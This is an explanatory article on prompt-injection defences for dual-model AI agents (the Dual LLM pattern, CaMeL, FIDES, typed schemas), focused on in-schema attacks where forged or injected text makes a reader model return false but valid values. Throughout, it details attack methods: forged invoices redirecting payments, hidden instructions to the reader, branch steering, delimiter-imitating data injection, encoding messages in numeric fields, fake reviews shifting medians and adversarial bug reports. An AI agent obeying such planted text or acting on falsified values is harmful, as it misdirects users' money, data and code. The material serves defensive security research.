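# Attacks inside the schema: how injected text corrupts extracted data in dual-model AI agents

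## How dual-model agents separate planning from reading

A dual-model agent is an AI agent that divides its work between two language models so that attackers cannot take control of it through the text it reads. One model, the planner, receives the user's request, decides what to do and controls the tools. The other, the reader, processes emails, web pages and any other text that an attacker may have written. It has no tools and only returns answers. The software developer Simon Willison proposed this design in 2023, and research groups at Google DeepMind and Microsoft have since built working systems based on it. The split stops an attacker from giving the agent new commands, but an attacker can still make the reader return false answers, which the agent then acts on.

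An ordinary agent uses a single model. Software lists the available tools (search the inbox, send an email, make a payment) in the model's prompt, and the model calls one by producing text in an agreed format. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final reply. Everything the agent has read therefore sits in the same prompt as the user's request.

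Language models operate directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *AgentDojo*). Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a plumber's invoice that came by email, and somebody has added a line to the email asking for a second payment to another account. The model may follow the added line as though the user had written it. This attack, in which hidden text makes an agent carry out a command its user never gave, is called instruction injection.

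AgentDojo, the usual test environment for these attacks, contains 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, Slack, travel booking and online banking. Each of its 629 security tests pairs a user task with an attacker's goal, plants text in the data the agent's tools return, and checks the state of the simulated accounts to see whether the attacker succeeded.

### The Dual LLM pattern

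Developers can train models to resist injected instructions or filter their inputs, but Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, class these measures as heuristics that give no guarantee. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, instead assumed that a model exposed to untrusted text could "go rogue at any moment", so he gave it no tools. Because a useful assistant has to both read email and act, he assigned the two jobs to separate models and put conventional software, the controller, between them. The controller talks to the user, queries both models and runs the tools.

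Willison's own example is a request to summarise the latest email:

1. The controller passes the request to the planner.
2. The planner asks for the latest email and assigns it to a variable, $VAR1. The controller fetches the email and stores the text under that name.
3. The planner asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller replaces the name with the email's text and sends the resulting prompt to the reader.
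4. The reader returns a summary. The controller stores it as $VAR2 and tells the planner only that the summary is ready.
5. The planner asks the controller to display $VAR2, and the controller puts the text on the user's screen.

Neither the email nor the summary enters the planner's prompt. $VAR2 is an opaque variable, a value that the plan can pass on but the planner cannot read. The plan can also use opaque variables as arguments in tool calls. In a case that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, the reader finds an email address in untrusted text, the planner calls the email tool with the variable as the recipient, and the software substitutes the real address only when the tool is called. An extracted value is a field value that the reader returns and the plan uses in this way.

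Willison allowed one exception. If the reader's job is to sort text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and then safely show it to the planner. Later systems extend this idea by letting the plan specify a schema, a fixed set of fields and data types that the reader's answer must fit.

He called the result "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner defeats the protection. The pattern also trusts the user's request, so an attacker's text reaches the planner directly if the user pastes it into that request.

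### CaMeL: the whole plan first

Google DeepMind published CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025. Its planner receives the user's request but nothing from the inbox or the web, and it writes the entire plan in advance as a program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter then runs the program. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the interpreter makes the tool calls, while the program calls the reader like any other function, passing it a question and some text. The reader returns a value, which the interpreter stores in a variable.

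*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants the agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The program fetches the email, has the reader extract Bob's address under a schema that accepts only an email address, and sends the reminder to whatever address the reader returns. The interpreter can add a second layer of defence to this separation by checking a policy before each tool call, using provenance labels that record where each value came from.

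Real plans are somewhat longer. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that the plans CaMeL writes for AgentDojo average about 52 lines of code, with 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 conditional branches. Because the Python subset leaves out constructs such as arbitrary while loops, software can determine the order of the calls before any of them runs. Nikolaou and colleagues use this to translate each plan into a finite-state machine and reject unsafe plans before the agent calls any tool.

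### FIDES: one step at a time

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that keeps the ordinary agent loop. The planner chooses one tool call, receives the result, and chooses the next, but FIDES hides any part of the result that is less trusted than what the planner's prompt already holds. It stores that part in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. An email can thus reach the planner with some fields visible and variable names in place of the subject and body.

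The planner can use a hidden value in two ways. It can send the value to the reader with a question, and the reader returns the answer as a new variable, optionally constrained by a schema. Or it can call a tool named *inspect*, which puts the content into the planner's own prompt. Costa and colleagues illustrate both with a request to read three emails and create a calendar event if any contains a meeting request. The reader returns true or false, and the planner inspects that value. If it is true, the planner has the reader extract the event details and passes them to the calendar tool without inspecting them.

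So the FIDES planner sometimes receives information derived from untrusted text, in this case a single bit. How often this happens depends partly on the planner's choices. The FIDES system prompt, reproduced in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), includes instructions for querying the reader about values hidden behind variable identifiers. It also gives the planner the option of expanding a variable into its own context.

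According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), FIDES has one fixed loop, whereas CaMeL's control structure is whatever code the planner writes. FIDES also used far more tokens when Foerster and colleagues adapted both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their CaMeL version added 1.88 times the tokens of an undefended agent, while their FIDES version added 29.6 times because it sends the planner the full history again at every step.

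### What the separation guarantees

The guarantee rests on the distinction between control flow and data flow, either of which an attacker might want to influence. Control flow is which tool calls run, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow is the path of values into tool arguments, conditions and answers. Foerster and colleagues state that the dual-model design protects control flow but not data flow.

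If the planner finishes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, untrusted text cannot add, remove or reorder its steps. Dongol (2026) sets this out in a formal model in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*. In the model, a plan is a fixed list of commands, which can read trusted input, read untrusted text, query the reader, call a tool, or jump to another line, sometimes depending on a condition. Dongol compares two agents that run the same list. One has an honest reader, while in the other the attacker chooses the reader's answers and may base them on everything the query contains. Even so, the two agents can differ only in the answers to queries. An injection cannot add a call, and in Dongol's words it "can only make an answer wrong", which the plan then uses.

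This is a strong result because it does not depend on how well the reader resists manipulation. Even a better attack on the reader gives the attacker no new commands. The result still needs careful interpretation.

A plan may contain a condition that tests an extracted value. The attacker still cannot add a new branch to the plan, but a false value can determine which existing branch runs.

FIDES does not fix a plan in advance, so its guarantee holds only while the planner's prompt is free of untrusted text. Costa and colleagues ran AgentDojo's attacks against agents based on GPT-4o with policy checks switched off, and excluded the cases that the benchmark had misjudged. A single-model agent suffered 152 successful injections, while a planner that could pass variables along but never open them suffered none. FIDES, whose planner can open them, suffered 21. It ran without enforced schemas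 in this test, so an opened variable could hold free text. The zero is good evidence that isolation alone protects against injected commands, and the 21 show how quickly that protection weakens once the planner opens variables.

Full isolation makes an agent less useful. If a user asks it to complete today's entries in a to-do app, the planner cannot work out the steps without reading the entries. In the same experiments, without attacks, the planner that never opened variables finished 47.5% of the workspace tasks, compared with 63.5% for FIDES and 75% for the single-model agent. Better models narrow such gaps, but they still cannot plan steps that are specified only in the hidden text.

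All of these designs leave data flow open to attack unless another defense protects it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an agent that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. An attacker who plants text in the calendar cannot redirect the email, because the address is written in the plan, but can rewrite the body freely. The CaMeL team found a worse case in Willison's original pattern. A user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planner has to rely on the reader to find the address, so an attacker who can plant text in the notes can make the reader return a different one, redirecting the document. Willison acknowledged this flaw in his design.

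### A plumber's invoice

None of this requires the attacker to hide an instruction anywhere. An invented example shows why. A user writes: "Pay the plumber's invoice that came by email." From that sentence alone, the planner produces a plan like this one:

```
email   = find_email("plumber's invoice")
invoice = ask_reader("Extract the payment details", email,
                     schema = {payee: text, account_number: text,
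                               amount: number, due_date: date})
pay(account = invoice.account_number, amount = invoice.amount)
show_user("Paid", invoice.amount, "to", invoice.payee)
```

When there is no attack, the plumber's email is in the inbox. The reader returns four fields from it, including the amount and the account number, and the plan pays that amount to that account. In the attack, someone who knows about the plumber's visit sends an ordinary-looking invoice in the plumber's name before the plumber does. The invoice gives a different account number and contains no instructions to the agent.

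| | Honest email | Forged email |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | Harlow Plumbing | Harlow Plumbing |
| Account number | 20417733 | 58830146 |
| Amount | £240 | £240 |
| Due date | 14 March | 14 March |
| Resulting payment | £240 to the plumber | £240 to the attacker |

Both runs execute the same four lines in the same order. The reader also works correctly in the second run, since it accurately copies what the email contains and its answer fits the schema. The planner never receives the account number and could not check it anyway. Even the confirmation is identical, because the plan builds it from the payee field, which the attacker did not change.

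*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) analyses a similar payment, but with invoices that contain instructions. One tells the agent to pay Mallory £1,000 as well, and another tells it to delete the email afterwards. Both fail against a dual-model agent with the plan above, because the plan contains one payment and no deletion. Another invoice says to change the payee to Mallory. This can work if the reader follows the instruction, but the attacker does not need an instruction, because an invoice that names Mallory in its payee field leads to the same payment. The separation blocks the extra transfer to the attacker requested in the AgentDojo bill that Dongol analyses, but the forged plumber's invoice only needs the agent to make the payment its user asked for.

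## What counts as an attack inside the schema

The forged invoice is an example of an in-schema attack, in which untrusted text changes an extracted value to the attacker's benefit while the reader's answer still fits the schema. Such an attack meets three conditions:

1. The answer fits the schema. Every field has the right type, so the software accepts it.
2. The plan is unchanged. The agent runs only steps that the planner wrote to serve the user's request.
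3. An extracted value differs from what an honest reading of honest text would give, and the difference benefits the attacker.

An in-schema attack makes the reader return a false value that still fits the schema. That value may select the branch of the plan that the attacker prefers, which is called Branch Steering. A paragraph returned where the schema requires a number doesn't count, because software can reject it. Text that adds a tool call doesn't count either, because that is instruction injection, which the dual-model design blocks.

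The comparison with honest text is harder to apply. Honest text here means text that is truthful about what the field is meant to hold, and an honest reading is an accurate report of that text. In the plumber example, the field is meant to hold the plumber's account number, so the forger's number is a false value even though the reader copied it correctly.

### Hidden instructions and false text

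An attacker can produce a false value by hiding an instruction to the reader. For example, the attacker might add a line to the plumber's genuine invoice telling the reader to return a different account number. The right number is still in the text, but the reader follows the instruction and returns the wrong one. The attacker can also make the text itself false, as in the forged invoice. The reader then does its job properly, but the value is still wrong.

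Better training helps against hidden instructions because the reader already has what it needs to answer correctly. Developers can show a model many documents with planted instructions and reward it for ignoring them. Training cannot solve the problem of false text in the same way. Suppose the forged invoice matches, word for word, the one the plumber would have sent after changing banks. A reader that sees only the email must give the same answer in both cases, and in one of them it will be wrong. Somebody has to check the account number against another source, such as an earlier invoice or a phone call.

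*PIArena* (2026) tested both hidden instructions and false information on questions that a model answers from retrieved passages. Plainly worded hidden instructions succeeded in 49% of cases without a defence and 5% with SecAlign++, a model trained to ignore such instructions. An attack that kept rewriting its text in response to failures reached only 8% against SecAlign++. False passages that supported a wrong answer, without using any instructions, succeeded in 81% of cases without a defence and 58% with SecAlign++. The two kinds of attack had different goals, so these figures are not strictly comparable. SecAlign++ also answered fewer questions correctly when there was no attack (78%, against 91% without a defence). One detector stopped nearly all the false passages, but the system then answered no questions correctly, even from clean passages.

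Training against hidden instructions also protects less well than the usual tests suggest. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared hidden instructions to do something unrelated to the user's task with hidden instructions to give a nearly correct answer. An instruction of the second kind might change the time in a workshop announcement the user requested from 10 a.m. to 11 a.m. The figures below give the share of language tasks on which the attack succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

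| Model | Unrelated goal | Nearly correct, false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% |

Meta-SecAlign-70B is an open-weight model trained specifically to resist injection. The models ran with reasoning off or set low where possible, and their answers did not have to fit a schema. The right-hand column is still more relevant to dual-model agents, because a schema forces the attacker to ask for something that looks like a legitimate answer.

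Some attacks give the reader no instructions but still depend on it making a mistake. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests planted text that imitates the punctuation separating one record from the next. The email software treats the planted text as part of the attacker's message, but the model reads it as a second message that seems to come from a colleague. Against an agent based on GPT-5.2 with no added defence, this attack succeeded in 49.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for ordinary instruction injection. It still succeeded in 25.0% of cases against CaMeL with its policies switched off, because the reader extracted the wrong values.

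This kind of misreading is at least partly fixable. When Choi and colleagues added random characters to the field names in JSON data so that an attacker could not imitate them, the attack success rate against models tested on their own fell from 31–43% to at most 3%. In full agents, it fell only to 28.7%. The attacks that still worked added a fake item to a list the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra transaction in a history it was adding up.

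### Prompt injection and data injection

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) draws a related distinction between prompt injection and data injection for agents in general. A prompt injection tells the agent to call a tool or perform a task, while a data injection only supplies information that the agent uses in doing what the user asked. *SPA* (2026) makes the same point with a bank transfer that follows the intended plan but goes to an account the attacker chose.

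Kim and colleagues compare prompt injection to code injection in ordinary software, where an attacker inserts code into a running program and the computer executes it. Operating systems guard against this by marking the memory that holds data as non-executable. Data-only attacks avoid that protection by leaving the program's code alone and changing the values it works on. An attacker might overwrite the variable that records whether a user is an administrator, and the program's own code would then grant access.

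The analogy suits dual-model agents well. The plan corresponds to the code, and keeping untrusted text away from the planner corresponds to making data non-executable. Kim and colleagues caution that the influence of any piece of data is hard to trace in an ordinary agent, because the agent decides its next action as it goes. That is less of a problem in CaMeL, whose plan is a program. The analogy is weaker in another respect, because a data-only attack exploits a flaw in the software, whereas the forged invoice arrives through the inbox that the agent is supposed to read.

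Data injection takes two forms in this scheme. In an unsafe data flow, untrusted data reaches a tool's arguments or the final answer, as when an agent emails someone a summary of a news article and the summary includes a phishing link. In an unsafe control flow, the agent treats data as instructions because the user's request calls for it, as when a user asks it to find a program's installation guide and follow it. An agent that fixes its plan in advance cannot add steps from the guide, but it is still open to unsafe data flows.

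*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies attackers by the tools they need. A control-flow adversary needs a tool that the user's task does not require, such as a payment tool when the user only asked for a summary. A data-flow adversary uses tools that the task already requires and changes their arguments. The paper describes data-flow attacks as harder to stop, since removing unneeded tools does not help. These definitions don't clearly cover a second, unrequested payment, which needs no new tool but is more than a changed argument. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) covers this case by separating attacks that add, remove, replace or reorder actions from those that change only arguments and output.

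Applied to the plumber's invoice, the schemes give these results:

| What the email contains | Kim and colleagues | He and colleagues | In-schema attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to delete the email after paying | Prompt injection | Control flow | No |
| An instruction to return another account number | Prompt injection | Data flow | Yes |
| A forged invoice with no instructions | Data injection | Data flow | Yes |

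In-schema attacks therefore include some prompt injections as well as data injections. Some papers use "data injection" more narrowly. Choi and colleagues reserve "agent data injection" for untrusted data that a model mistakes for trusted data, such as a forged sender's name. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) applies "data injection" to professional content, such as lists of skills or invented experience, that applicants hide in their résumés.

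### Hard cases

A seller falsely describes a jacket as waterproof, and an agent shopping for a waterproof jacket buys it. If the schema has a field for whether the jacket is waterproof, this is an in-schema attack by false text. False advertising counts as an attack here because the seller has done the same thing as the forger of the invoice. A boast that the jacket is the best on the market does not qualify, because the definition requires a value that misstates a fact.

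Invented experience on a résumé works the same way. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites a study of about 200,000 résumés that found fabricated qualifications can work more reliably than injected instructions, because many screening systems extract a résumé into fixed fields before scoring it. A hidden list of skills that the applicant really has would not be an in-schema attack, because the extracted value would be true.

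Suppose the plan has the reader copy a customer review word for word, and the review is fake. An exact copy is still the correct value, because the field records only what the review says. The attack begins if the plan then has the reader use that review to determine whether the product is reliable. That value describes the product, so the fake review can make it false.

Requests to follow a document's instructions are harder to classify. Chang et al. give the example of a document that says "Send the completed report to the address below." This sentence is content if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. He et al. exclude cases where a user tells an agent to complete the to-do list in a file that an attacker can edit, since the attacker then only has to add items. Kim et al. count such cases as attacks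 because they think users cannot foresee everything that an ambiguous request might permit. Their system asks the user before it lets the document's text reach the planner. None of these cases are in-schema attacks, because the steps come from the document and so the plan changes.

A user may also let a document decide only part of what happens. An example from He and colleagues is a request to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob otherwise. They would count sending the email to Carol, whom the user never mentioned, as an attack. A fixed plan that contains only Alice's and Bob's addresses cannot send it to her. But an in-schema attack can still send Bob's email to Alice, if a hidden line on the page makes the reader report the wrong language.

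Finally, a reader can make a mistake without being attacked, such as taking an invoice number for the amount due. The false value looks the same as the result of an attack, and the supplier may even profit from it, but nobody wrote the text to cause it. Gong and colleagues separate attacks from errors by repeating each task without the injected instruction and discounting any failure that still occurs. This works when the attacker adds a line to a genuine document, but it is harder with a forged invoice, because removing the attack removes the whole document.

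### The dispute over scope

Researchers disagree about whether misleading inputs count as prompt injection. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt injection as any input that makes a model deviate from the task it was given. It excludes incorrect or bogus inputs from its threat model because they leave the task unchanged, though it accepts that they can do harm. In its design, the reader can pass the planner only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, none of which can carry a command. The narrow scope makes it possible to offer a guarantee against injected commands, since no design of this kind could guarantee that everything the reader reads is true.

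The case for a broader scope starts from the user's intentions. Choi and colleagues define the security goal as keeping an agent's actions consistent with those intentions, regardless of external content. By that definition, a payment to the attacker is a security failure whether the attacker used a command or a false account number. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) treats prompt injection as a form of social engineering, and one of its examples is an email containing misinformation that leads an agent to share the user's bank statements. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that recognising such an attack can be as hard as recognising a lie, so developers should limit the damage a deceived agent can do.

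Chang and colleagues also count attacks that change only content, such as an instruction hidden in a $500 invoice that makes an agent report a total of $50. Because their taxonomy classifies injected instructions, it supports counting hidden instructions to the reader as attacks but is less relevant to text that is simply false.

The narrow position is reasonable for false text but much weaker for hidden instructions. If the user's agent asks the reader for the account number on an invoice, and a hidden line makes the reader return a different one, the reader has deviated from its task. This is a prompt injection by Jacob and colleagues' definition, even though the planner's task is intact. They argue that an attack on the reader does not harm the agent overall because the reader does not select actions. But they later concede that an attacker could use the reader to mislead the planner,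 and call this "arguably distinct from prompt injection".

The choice of scope affects what a security result covers. Jacob and colleagues tested a shopping agent whose reader turns each product review into two scores, and their design cut the attack success rate from 31.7% to zero. The planted text was a command for the agent to leave the product's page. The test did not include text requesting a low score from the reader, or an ordinary fake review that would earn one. A shop could use this result as evidence about injected commands, but it would need other evidence about fake reviews.

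The choice of scope also affects who has to deal with false values. Under the narrow scope, that falls to payment policies, human checks and whoever supplies the data, while under the broad scope a prompt injection defence that lets false values through is incomplete. He et al. include data-flow attacks but exclude cases where the user lets content an attacker can modify fully determine a critical argument. A request to pay whatever account an invoice names arguably fits that exclusion, in which case the forged plumber's invoice could send £240 to the attacker without counting as a failure of either defence.

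## What an attacker can convey through a typed field

Some tasks require the planner to use information from the untrusted text. An agent that fixes software bugs, for example, must choose which file to edit based on what a bug report describes. Jacob and colleagues handle such tasks with type-directed privilege separation, in which the planner can receive integers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, but no free text. An attacker can then no longer send text to the planner, but can still influence which of the permitted values it receives.

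### Why these types cannot carry a command

A true-or-false value cannot contain an instruction. A choice from a fixed list may contain words, but the developer vets every option in advance, so an attacker can only select one of them. Jacob and colleagues argue that numbers are safe because an instruction needs some free text, which a number doesn't contain.

A numeric field blocks injected text only if its range is small. Computers store text as numbers, so a long enough integer can encode any sentence, and a planner that worked out the encoding could read it. A score from 0 to 10 is far too small to encode a sentence. But the design's integer type allows any whole number, so the developer has to set a range for each integer field.

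Arrays raise the same problem, because a list of small numbers can spell out a message one letter at a time. *Hiding in Plain Floats* (2026) studies a related attack, in which floating-point data carries hidden text to a model. Jacob and colleagues keep arrays short to rule out this kind of decoding, but they do not give a maximum length, and in two of their three schemas the reader chooses how many items to return. Since an attacker may control the reader, the software that checks the answer has to enforce a length limit.

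In FIDES, Costa and colleagues similarly attach each answer's type to its provenance label, so a policy can accept a true-or-false answer drawn from an untrusted email but reject a string from the same email. The case studies by Jacob and colleagues are better evidence of how typed answers work in practice, because the FIDES experiments did not enforce schemas.

### The three case studies

Jacob and colleagues built three agents, each in an undefended version that reads the untrusted text directly and a defended version that receives only typed answers. They ran both versions with and without planted commands.

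| Agent | Model | Test set | Tasks completed: undefended | Tasks completed: defended | Attack success: undefended | Attack success: defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 500 requests | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 100 email threads | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 180 bug reports | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping agent searches WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products. WebShop has no customer reviews, so GPT-4o wrote some. For each review, the reader returns two integers from 0 to 10 that rate how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. The planner works with the median of each score and the number of reviews. A request counted as completed if the agent earned the full reward in three of five trials. The reward depends on the product's attributes and price. The two versions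 differed by only three requests out of 500.

The researchers picked a random review of the target product and added a command to leave the page. They counted the attack as successful when the agent visited the product's page but chose something else, again in three of five trials. The 31.7% is a share of the products that the agent had found without an attack, not of all 500 requests. The planner still reads the rest of the product page as ordinary text, including the seller's description, so the zero covers commands from reviewers but not from sellers.

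The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email. Its reader turns the email thread into a list of suggested times, each chosen from a fixed set of slots, plus a free-text description that the planner cannot read. A task counted as completed if the agent booked a slot when both people were free. In the attack, the other person asked for the user's calendar data for the whole week. Every event description in the user's calendar contained a marker phrase, and the attack succeeded if that phrase appeared in any email the agent sent.

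The bug-fixing agent worked on real GitHub issues from SWE-bench Lite, a standard coding benchmark, and completed a task if its patch passed the benchmark's tests. The planted command told it to create an unrelated file, and the attack succeeded if the patch contained that file. The undefended agent fixed 123 of the 180 bugs, while the defended one fixed only 81. Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to the important role of natural language in real bug reports, which a handful of numbers and categories cannot replace.

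The three zeros confirm what the design implies, since the planner never received the commands. But none of the three criteria measured false answers that fit the schema. The bug-fixing test checked only for an extra file, so it would have missed a repair in the wrong place. The calendar test checked only for a marker phrase, so it would have missed a false meeting location. The shopping test came closest, because it would have counted a false score that changed the purchase, but the planted command was not written to produce a false score.

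All the planted commands were also fairly blatant, but OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that "our methods do not prevent manipulation through misinformation or deception".

### Counting the possible answers

Counting the answers a schema allows is one way to measure the attacker's remaining influence. *NIFuzz* (2025), which studies programs that leak secrets, calculates channel capacity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct outputs, so four possible outputs give two bits. The same calculation works for a dual-model agent, although the information travels in the opposite direction, from the attacker's text into the agent.

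Each review in the shopping study can produce 11 × 11 = 121 pairs of scores, or about 6.9 bits. Other fields compare as follows:

| Field | Possible answers | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | 2 | 1.0 |
| Yes, no or unclear | 3 | 1.6 |
| One score from 0 to 10 | 11 | 3.5 |
| Bug category in the bug-fixing study | 52 | 5.7 |
| Two scores from 0 to 10 | 121 | 6.9 |
| Eight-digit account number | 100,000,000 | 26.6 |

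*L3M* (2026) presents a system for running AI agents in which a quarantined reader answers one question about a web page, such as whether a bug report describes a fault in the parser. Software accepts only yes, no or unclear, and turns any other reply into unclear. The page can therefore convey at most 1.6 bits per call, provided that timing and failures reveal nothing more. *L3M* points out that the answer can still be wrong.

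The "unclear" option is useful when benign text does not contain the answer. *SPA* similarly tells its reader to return an explicit failure value in such cases, if the schema has one. But an attacker who only needs to stop the task can try to make the reader return that value.

Small answer sets do not suit every task. Garby and colleagues sketch a function that marks an untrusted value as trusted only if it appears on a fixed list of *n* values. This should let through at most log₂ *n* bits, although they leave a formal proof to future work. The function would work for true-or-false answers and categories. But their banking agent mostly needs to extract account numbers and payment amounts, and the function would reject these because no short list contains them. A short list would not work for the plumber's invoice either, because the agent has to be able to pay an account it has never seen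 before, so the account number can carry 26.6 bits.

An attacker can also convey more when the agent asks several questions about the same page. Ten true-or-false answers can form 1,024 combinations, or ten bits. The shopping agent reduces this effect by taking medians. The median of whole-number scores from 0 to 10 can only be one of 21 values (0, 0.5, 1 and so on), so two medians give 441 combinations, or 8.8 bits. If the planner sees only these medians, the attacker can't exceed that limit by writing more reviews, except through what the review count itself conveys.

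The amount of information a field can carry is a poor guide to the harm an attacker can do through it. One bit is enough to flip a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a refund or delete a backup. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) examines AI tools that read security logs, and one of its defences restricts the model's verdict to benign, suspicious or malicious. This limits the verdict to 1.6 bits per log entry, which is still enough for an intruder who needs the model to return "benign".

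*Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization* (2025) raises the same objection to counting bits in ordinary software. It compares two memory errors that let an attacker choose among equally many write sizes. One is less dangerous because its larger writes crash the program, but both score the same on a measure that counts choices. For a typed field, low capacity is a good reason to think that no command can get through. To find out what a false answer could do, the developer has to check what the agent does with each possible value.

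### How easily attackers change a typed answer

Restricting the form of a model's answer does not make the model harder to persuade. In *Same Facts, Different Decision*, Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) studied models that can return only a probability, an option or a score. They cite earlier tests of one such model, Jev, in which explicit injected instructions changed just 1.8% of its decisions to the attacker's chosen answer. Their own attack adds as many as ten short comments that argue for a wrong answer without stating new facts or giving orders. In one example, two comments interpreted a phrase in a sarcastic film review as praise, and Jev changed its rating from negative to neutral.

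This attack changed 34.7% of the decisions that Jev had got right, and 47–67% on five other models. The attacker could make up to 100 queries for each item and see the model's scores or probabilities after every attempt. Somebody posting a review on a shopping site would rarely have either advantage. Even so, the gap between 1.8% and 34.7% suggests that testing only blatant commands can greatly underestimate the risk to a typed field.

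Blatant commands sometimes change numeric scores. Several researchers have tested this by hiding instructions in scientific papers and asking language models to review the papers. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that a request for a positive review raised the average rating of 1,441 papers by only about 0.35 points, to 7.21. Other attacks had much larger effects, and GPT-5-mini gave a perfect 10 in 30% of cases. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found that simple injections could produce acceptance scores for up to 100% of papers, but many of the models gave over 95% of papers an acceptance score even without injections.

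Average changes can also hide large effects on individual papers. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), the review system with the smallest average change in score still had a standard deviation of up to 2.46 points, and the injected text strongly influenced its written reviews. Another system's scores barely moved, probably because it rated almost everything between 4 and 6. A developer who tests a score field should look at individual shifts, especially those that cross a threshold the agent uses.

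An agent could also ask for a confidence score and send doubtful cases to a person. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) tests this defense on models that classify news articles and film reviews. Confidence often differs between clean and attacked inputs, but not reliably enough to stop the attacks. One version of the planted text includes a claim that the label is certain.

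### Review scores and the median

The median also protects the shopping agent. In an invented example, a product has seven honest reviews with support scores of 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9 and 10. The median is 9 and the mean is 8.57. A competitor then posts false reviews that each score zero.

| False reviews added | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 8.57 |
| 1 | 8.5 | 7.50 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.00 |
| 6 | 7 | 4.62 |
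| 7 | 3.5 | 4.29 |
| 8 | 0 | 4.00 |

One zero lowers the mean by more than a point but the median by only half a point. As long as there are fewer false reviews than honest ones, the median cannot fall below the lowest honest score, which is 7. The seventh zero brings it down to 3.5, halfway between 0 and 7. With eight zeros the median is 0, which is further from the honest result than the mean is.

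The median therefore protects well against one extreme review, such as the single altered review in the WebShop test. This only works because the reader scores each review separately, so an instruction hidden in one review can change only that review's two scores. If the reader scored all the reviews in a single prompt, one hidden instruction might change every score, and taking the median would not help.

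The median gives much less protection to products with few reviews. If a new product has one honest review with a score of 8, one false zero reduces the median to 4. The planner has the review count, so it can treat small samples with caution. But each false review also raises that count, which makes the false median look better supported.

Small changes to a score can also change the agent's decision. Suppose an agent buys whichever of two products has the higher median review score. One has a median of 9 from seven honest reviews, and its rival has a median of 8.5. An attacker then posts two reviews with scores of zero, which lower the first product's median to 8, and the agent buys the rival. The new median is still within the range of the honest scores.

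The relevance score does not prevent this. Jacob and colleagues have the planner compute the two medians separately, so a review that the reader marks as irrelevant still counts towards the support median. Leaving out reviews with low relevance would remove some crude attacks, but not a well-written fake review about the right product, which deserves a high relevance score.

### Sending a repair to the wrong file

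The bug-fixing schema allows far more answers. The reader picks one of 52 bug categories and one of three sizes of repair, then lists the regions of code that seem to be involved. Each region has a file number, a first and last line, and one of eight roles, such as "suspected to contain the bug". In a project with 1,000 files of 500 lines each, a single region can take about a billion different values, enough to carry about 30 bits.

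A model that never sees the bug report uses this information to explore a clean copy of the code and write three repair plans. A separate judge, which sees the report, picks the best plan but can return only its number. The planner then carries out that plan. So an attacker has two ways to influence the repair, by changing the regions and by affecting the judge's choice.

Every field could pass validation and still be wrong. Software can check that a file exists and has at least 500 lines, but not that it contains the bug. If a false report makes the reader name the wrong file, the planner may waste effort or edit code that already works. The judge's choice gives the attacker less freedom because another model wrote all three plans without seeing the report, but all three may start from the same false location.

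False bug reports work against ordinary repair agents. *Red Teaming Program Repair Agents* (2025) describes how error traces, stated requirements and example code in a report guide an agent to the part of the program it should repair. Its attack rewrites genuine reports so that the agent fixes the bug but also adds vulnerable code. In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (2025), researchers gave 51 malicious reports to SWE-agent, a repair agent without a typed schema, and 46 of the resulting patches served the attacker's goal. Of the 14 reports designed to undo an earlier security fix, 13 succeeded.

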